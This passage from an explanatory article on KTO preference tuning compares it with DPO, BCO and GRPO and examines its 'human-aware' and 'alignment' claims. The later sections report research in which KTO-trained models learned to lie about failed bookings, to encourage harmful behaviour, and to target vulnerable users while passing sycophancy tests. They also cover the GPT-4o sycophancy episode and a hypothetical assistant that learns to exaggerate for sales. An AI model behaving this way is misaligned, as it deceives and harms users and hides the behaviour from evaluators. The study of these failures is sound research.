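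KTO did worse here than in 2024. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the reference point, which collapsed to zero early in training in the run they plotted, and they argue that the clamp then holds the policy too close to the reference model. The collapse is unsurprising because they had first finetuned on the preferred responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this drives the estimate toward zero, though they consider it harmless. The learning rate may also have contributed. It was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ or lower throughout, at most a tenth of what KTO's designers recommend, and a rate that is too low would also keep the policy from moving much. But KTO was competitive at that same rate in 2024, so the learning rate can't fully explain the worse results.

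Response length may also have affected the UltraFeedback and Capybara results, which are not corrected for it. Language-model judges tend to favor longer answers even when told not to, as they were here. On Capybara, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 323 tokens per response after KTO, 387 after DPO and 417 after BCO.

### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, studied preference tuning when the feedback comes from a different kind of text than the model will face in use. They included an online method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that a reward model scores above the group's average. In one test, the feedback was on summaries of Reddit posts, and the target task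 was summarizing news articles. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's win rates on news against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

| Finetuning data | Feedback data | DPO | KTO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reddit | 58.1 | 41.0 | not tested |
| Reddit | Reddit | 38.3 | 51.1 | 58.8 |
| Reddit and news | Reddit | 68.5 | 55.4 | 60.7 |
| News | Reddit | 56.8 | 56.4 | 63.1 |
| Synthetic news | Synthetic news | 78.5 | 83.0 | 80.2 |

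No method wins in every row. KTO beats DPO by 13 points when both stages use Reddit data, but loses by 13 when finetuning also includes news. GRPO beats KTO in every row with human feedback. The first row only partly supports the 2024 finding that KTO can do without finetuning. On Reddit posts, KTO scored 79.0 without finetuning and 81.1 with it, which agrees with the finding. On news, KTO scored 10 points lower without finetuning, while DPO did much better without it.

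The choice of loss explains little of the high scores in the last row. For the synthetic data, Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write summaries and labeled these as better than the reference summaries. They then tested whether a model could beat those same references. Plain finetuning on the synthetic summaries scored 83.4, so KTO brought no improvement. Training on such data also made the models' outputs much less varied.

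In a milder shift, from engineering questions to cooking questions, the better method also depended on the finetuning data. DPO scored 62.0 to KTO's 59.0 after finetuning on engineering alone, but KTO scored 66.3 to DPO's 58.8 after finetuning on both subjects. Because the results vary this much, a single comparison is weak evidence about which loss is better in general.

### Offline and online training

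Training the policy on its own fresh responses seems to matter more than the choice between KTO and DPO. Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with offline and online versions of KTO, DPO and GRPO, using about the same amount of data for each. (Two of the three researchers also worked on the original KTO paper.) In the online versions, the current policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair. For KTO, they split each pair into a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Even KTO did better with these comparison-based labels than with labels assigned by fixed score thresholds.

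They also tested "humanline" versions of each loss. These versions replace the reference model at regular intervals, here at every step, with a copy of the policy from one step earlier. They also clip each token's log-probability ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5, to limit how much any single token can contribute. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates, with the uncorrected rates in parentheses.

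| Method | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) |
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) |

Switching from offline to online training multiplied the corrected win rates by 1.3 for KTO, 1.4 for DPO and 1.6 for GRPO. Offline, KTO and DPO scored about the same, this time with KTO trained at the learning rate its designers recommend. Online, DPO led KTO by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance, since scores like these have standard errors of about 1.3 points.

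Training with the humanline losses closed the gap on the corrected measure without any new samples. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but clipping was necessary to close the gap completely. KTO's uncorrected rate hardly changed because the humanline model gave much shorter answers. When Liu and colleagues used offline responses from a different model, Gemma2-9B-Instruct, the humanline KTO model gave longer answers and its uncorrected rate rose to 20.3.

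The source of the data can matter a great deal. With a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, humanline DPO scored 67.5 using responses from Gemma2-9B-Instruct, which matched online training at 66.5, but only 56.3 using responses from the weaker Llama model. Liu and colleagues suggest checking in advance how probable the offline responses are under the reference model, since the least probable quarter of the data gave clearly worse results.

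Updating the reference model at every step makes KTO's implied reward measure only the effect of the latest update. Most examples should then stay close to the reference point, where the value curve is nearly straight. Any gain from humanline training therefore probably doesn't come from the curve's flattening farther from that point, which is supposed to protect KTO from noise.

### Which method for which data

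For thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from real users, the main candidates are KTO and BCO. The direct comparisons favor BCO, but BCO's designers ran them and used a low learning rate for KTO, so both methods are worth trying.

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better on preference pairs if the labels are clean and consistent, and KTO to do better if there is enough noise and disagreement. The later results give no reason to expect a large advantage for KTO on pairs. A team that has pairs can easily try both losses on the same data, though the learning rate needs separate tuning for each. Ratings of individual responses are a middle case because they can be turned into pairs, but doing so discards ties and the information that both answers were bad.

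A team should train online if it has enough computing power to keep generating responses and either a good reward model or a program that can check answers. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO. Humanline GRPO took about twice as long as offline GRPO, so it is an attractive compromise when the stored responses are good enough.

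## What "human-aware" and "alignment" mean in the paper

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO and DPO in a family they call *human-aware losses* (HALOs). They chose the name by analogy with hardware-aware methods, which engineers design around a chip's limits. A loss in this family scores a response's implied reward relative to a reference point.

### The definition and its revision

A loss $f$ is human-aware if it can take the form

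$$f = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the implied reward, possibly multiplied by a positive factor. $Q$ is a distribution over baseline responses, whose average reward is the reference point. The value function $v$ turns the difference between a response's reward and the reference point into a value, $a_{x,y}$ sets the sign and weight of each example, and $C$ is a constant that depends only on the data.

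In DPO, $Q$ puts all its weight on the rejected response, so the preferred response is compared only with the rejected one. The positive factor is $\beta$, the value function is $\log \sigma$, and $a$ is −1. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$ and implied rewards of 2 and −1, the preferred response scores 0.2 against a reference point of −0.1, which gives the same loss as before. KTO has the same form, but $Q$ is the distribution of the policy's own responses and $v$ is the logistic function.

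The version of the paper that Ethayarajh and colleagues posted on November 19, 2024 requires that the value function $v$ never decrease and that it be concave for gains, meaning each further nat above the reference point adds no more value than the one before. The proofs in the current, later version use only the first condition.

The difference matters for PPO, which the paper also counts as human-aware, because PPO meets only the looser definition with the value functions in the current proof. PPO multiplies a token's advantage, a measure of how much better the token is than expected, by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to limit each update. The value function for a good token is therefore $\min(e^z, 1+\epsilon)$, where $z$ is the token's implied reward and $\epsilon$ sets the clipping limit. This curve gets steeper until it reaches the cap, so sensitivity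 to gains increases, the opposite of what prospect theory describes. For a bad token, the curve has no cap on gains.

Neither version of the definition requires loss aversion or a curve that flattens as losses grow, as the human curve does. The flattening isn't required because, as Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, a minority of people are risk-averse about losses as well as gains. A straight line satisfies both versions, although it has no diminishing sensitivity and makes the reference point irrelevant to training. So a loss function can be human-aware in the technical sense and still have very little in common with human judgment.

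### Do these losses work because they mirror human biases?

The argument for taking the name "human-aware" more seriously is that losses of this form do better than others and that the form mirrors biases in how people value outcomes. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the biases built into these losses "work in part because they reflect human biases in decision-making."

For the first premise, they compared four methods on the same Pythia and Llama models as in their main experiments. DPO and the offline variant of PPO were the human-aware losses. The other two methods were conditional SFT and SLiC. Conditional SFT adds a "good" or "bad" marker to each response during training and supplies the "good" marker when the model is used. SLiC pushes the preferred response's probability above the rejected one's by a set margin while continuing to imitate good responses.

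The human-aware losses did at least as well as the other losses at every model size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so the significant results come from two Llama models. Only these two models, when trained with a human-aware loss, won at least half of their comparisons with the finetuning targets. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods improved much on finetuning.

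The experiment compares only two methods with two others, a small sample from a very large class of losses, and the pairs differ in other ways. DPO and offline PPO both measure changes against a reference model, while conditional SFT and the simplified SLiC in this experiment do not, and that difference alone might explain the gap. The offline PPO variant also benefited from several stabilizing adjustments, including an unusually wide clipping range and a redesigned network for predicting rewards.

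Methods within the family can differ more from each other than from methods outside it. In the UltraFeedback experiment, KTO averaged 39.9 over six benchmarks and DPO averaged 36.1. ORPO, which trains on preference pairs without a reference model, averaged 35.7, almost the same as DPO. The straight-line version of KTO, which collapsed on BBH, averaged well below the finetuned model's 35.9.

The second premise has trouble with loss aversion, the best-known bias of all. KTO's default weights contain none, since $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 and the logistic curve is symmetric. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried other weights on the same finetuned Mistral model. They kept the weight on bad responses at 1 and varied the weight on good ones, with these results on school math (GSM8K), difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) and programming (HumanEval):

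| Weight on good responses | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1 (default) | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

The first row weights bad responses twice as heavily as good ones, close to the median ratio of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses of money. This weighting lowered the GSM8K score by 6.5 points and the BBH score by 22. The reverse weighting also lowered performance, so the table is stronger evidence for balanced weights than against loss aversion in particular. HumanEval scores hardly changed.

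This is an imperfect test, because KTO's weights depend on a response's label, not on whether its reward is above or below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest following prospect theory more closely by giving a liked response a higher weight whenever its reward is below the reference point, but they leave this for future work.

DPO has loss aversion built in. On its curve, moving 2 units below the reference point lowers the value by 1.43, while moving 2 units above raises it by only 0.57, a ratio of about 2.5. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO the same curve in the concave ablation, its scores on GSM8K and BBH fell. Unlike KTO's usual curve, this one doesn't flatten for large losses. The human value function does flatten there, so the drop in scores is the best evidence for the second premise. But flattening also limits the influence of mislabeled examples, which would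 help whether or not people experience losses this way.

The resemblance is therefore not enough to support the conclusion, and there are simpler explanations. For example, Binary Classifier Optimization explains learning from single labels without any psychology. KTO's largest advantage over DPO was also on math problems with one correct answer, where the score doesn't depend on how people perceive gains and losses.

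### Money, text and nats

Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value curve for text is "almost certainly different" from the one for money, and they leave finding it to future work. The two settings also differ because a person who reads a chatbot's answer never sees its implied reward, while a person who wins a bet receives the money.

The paper justifies using the implied reward with the algebra behind DPO, which shows that the optimal policy's implied rewards rank answers to the same question in the same order as the true rewards. That result applies to the optimal policy, but training starts with every implied reward at zero.

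Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that preferences alone do not determine how much people value responses. Suppose one person's scores for two answers are 1 and 0, and another's are 6 and 5. The Bradley-Terry formula gives both people a 73% chance of choosing the first answer. But with a reference point of 0 and $\beta = 1$, the logistic curve gives the first person values of 0.73 and 0.50, and the second person values above 0.99 for both answers. The researchers suggest this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4.

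It is hard to see how. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the best policy unchanged, and the implied rewards depend only on the policy, so they can't reflect the difference either. The labels could reflect it if the second person gave both answers a thumbs-up, but in these experiments the labels came from preference pairs, and one answer in each pair always got a thumbs-down.

The paper's stated claims are more modest than its terminology. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain in a footnote that the name "human-aware" does not mean that a simple loss function is fully aware of human behavior. They also say that human-aware losses are not categorically better than others and that no single one is best everywhere. On this reading, prospect theory is a source of ideas for loss functions, and researchers use experiments to decide which ideas to keep. KTO is a good example of this approach.

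### Adding the perception of probability

Liu and colleagues extend the analogy to the weighting function, the part of prospect theory that KTO left out. In their example, a bet pays $50 with a probability of 60% and $100 with a probability of 20%, so the chance of winning at least $50 is 80%. Suppose a person perceives that 80% accurately but perceives the 20% chance of winning $100 as 30%. The $100 prize, the more extreme outcome, then gets a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the $50 prize gets the rest of the 0.8, which is 0.5 instead of 0.6.

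Liu and colleagues apply this to the responses a model might produce. If training is meant to maximize value as people perceive it, the training data should follow the distribution they perceive. They prove that the error in estimated utility is small when the distribution of the training data is close to the perceived one. Responses from the current policy should be closer to the perceived distribution than responses from another model, which would explain why online training tends to beat offline training.

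Liu and colleagues also derive the clipping in PPO and GRPO from a sampling procedure that imitates the human distortion. The procedure rejects tokens at random according to their probability ratios, and in a limiting case the randomness disappears, leaving a fixed range as in clipping. This shows that clipping is compatible with the theory, but not that clipping works because it imitates the distortion. Liu and colleagues chose their range because it performed best, not from measurements of how people perceive text.

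The theory suggested changes that improved offline training, which counts in its favor. But most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which Liu and colleagues justify on the grounds that the standard for judging the policy should change as the policy does. That reason doesn't require any distortion of probability. They also acknowledge that they assume the distortion has the same shape for text as for money, and that nothing guarantees this.

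### What "alignment" means here

In the KTO paper, as in much of the literature on training language models, *alignment* means a stage of training that uses feedback to make approved responses more likely. An aligned model is one that has been through this stage. Ethayarajh and colleagues measure success by benchmarks such as GSM8K and by win rates, with GPT-4 judging responses on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. In his announcement for Contextual AI, Ethayarajh calls alignment "critical for optimizing performance" and gives ChatGPT's refusal to say controversial things as an example of its effects.

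In AI safety, "alignment" often has a more demanding meaning. An aligned system tries to do what people want, including in situations that no test covers. A model that gives honest advice can have the same win rate as one that has learned what pleases the judge.

"What people want" can mean what they ask for, what they choose, what they would choose if better informed, or what is good for them and others. A thumbs-up is evidence of one person's reaction at one moment. Whether it is also evidence of what people want in any of these senses depends on the situation.

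The announcement gives "sale made" and "no sale made" as example labels for customer conversations. If an assistant correctly tells a customer that a product won't suit them and the customer leaves, KTO makes that answer less likely. If the assistant exaggerates and the customer buys, KTO makes the exaggeration more likely. The loss has worked as designed in both cases, and a win rate based on sales would show an improvement. The result may well suit the company, but it is aligned with customers' interests only to the extent that they buy what is good for them.

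### What training on approval can do

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of failure with KTO in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and they then trained it with KTO, using the conversations with especially good or bad feedback as thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

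The experiments used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of conversation. In the therapy setting, users wanted support for harmful behavior such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it. In the booking setting, the tool failed with an error users couldn't see, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In the other two settings, it learned to leave out the dangers when users asked for advice on risky actions, and to agree with extreme political opinions. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

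In these runs, all users rewarded the bad behavior, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encourage harmful behavior with them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity did not detect this. The model from the 2% experiment scored about the same as the original. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking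 instead.

KTO tends to ignore examples that the policy gets badly wrong, but this offers little protection here. These users consistently rewarded the same kind of bad answer, so the policy could move toward it in small steps.

The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues decided which of them would reward harmful answers. The experiments show what models trained with KTO learn from such feedback, but not how common it is among real people. Williams and colleagues attribute the problem to imperfect feedback rather than to KTO. They expect stronger optimizers to make it worse, and they found similar results in preliminary tests with a different training method.

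In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, in a passage that Willison (2025) highlighted on his blog.

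The update is not known to have involved KTO, and OpenAI named several changes that may have contributed, so the episode is weaker evidence about thumbs data than a controlled experiment would be. But it shows that the concern applies outside simulations. OpenAI also uses thumbs ratings in small-scale tests before a launch, and these tests are poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings.

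### Whose approval counts

Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the people who supply feedback, including those behind the public data sets used in the paper, do not represent the wider population, so developers may align a model to an unrepresentative group without realizing it. They add that making a model more helpful to one person may harm society, and that widespread use of KTO could make people's preferences more alike, since models influence what their users like.

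One reply is that a loss function works the same way wherever its labels come from. KTO can learn from a doctor's verdict on medical answers or a program's check of a calculation just as easily as from a sale. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that cheap binary feedback makes it easier to include groups data collectors usually overlook.

The reply is right about the source of the labels, and it puts much of the responsibility on whoever chooses them. But KTO is attractive in practice mainly because it can use feedback that companies already have, which mostly measures approval and sales. Also, when raters disagree, the loss with equal weights favors the majority's answer, and better sampling of raters would not change that.

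Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest serving different models to different users. That would give minorities more say, but it would also bring back the problem from the therapy experiment. Williams and colleagues warn that a model that adapts to a user's feedback can develop harmful behavior that appears only with that user, so tests on the general population are unlikely to find it.
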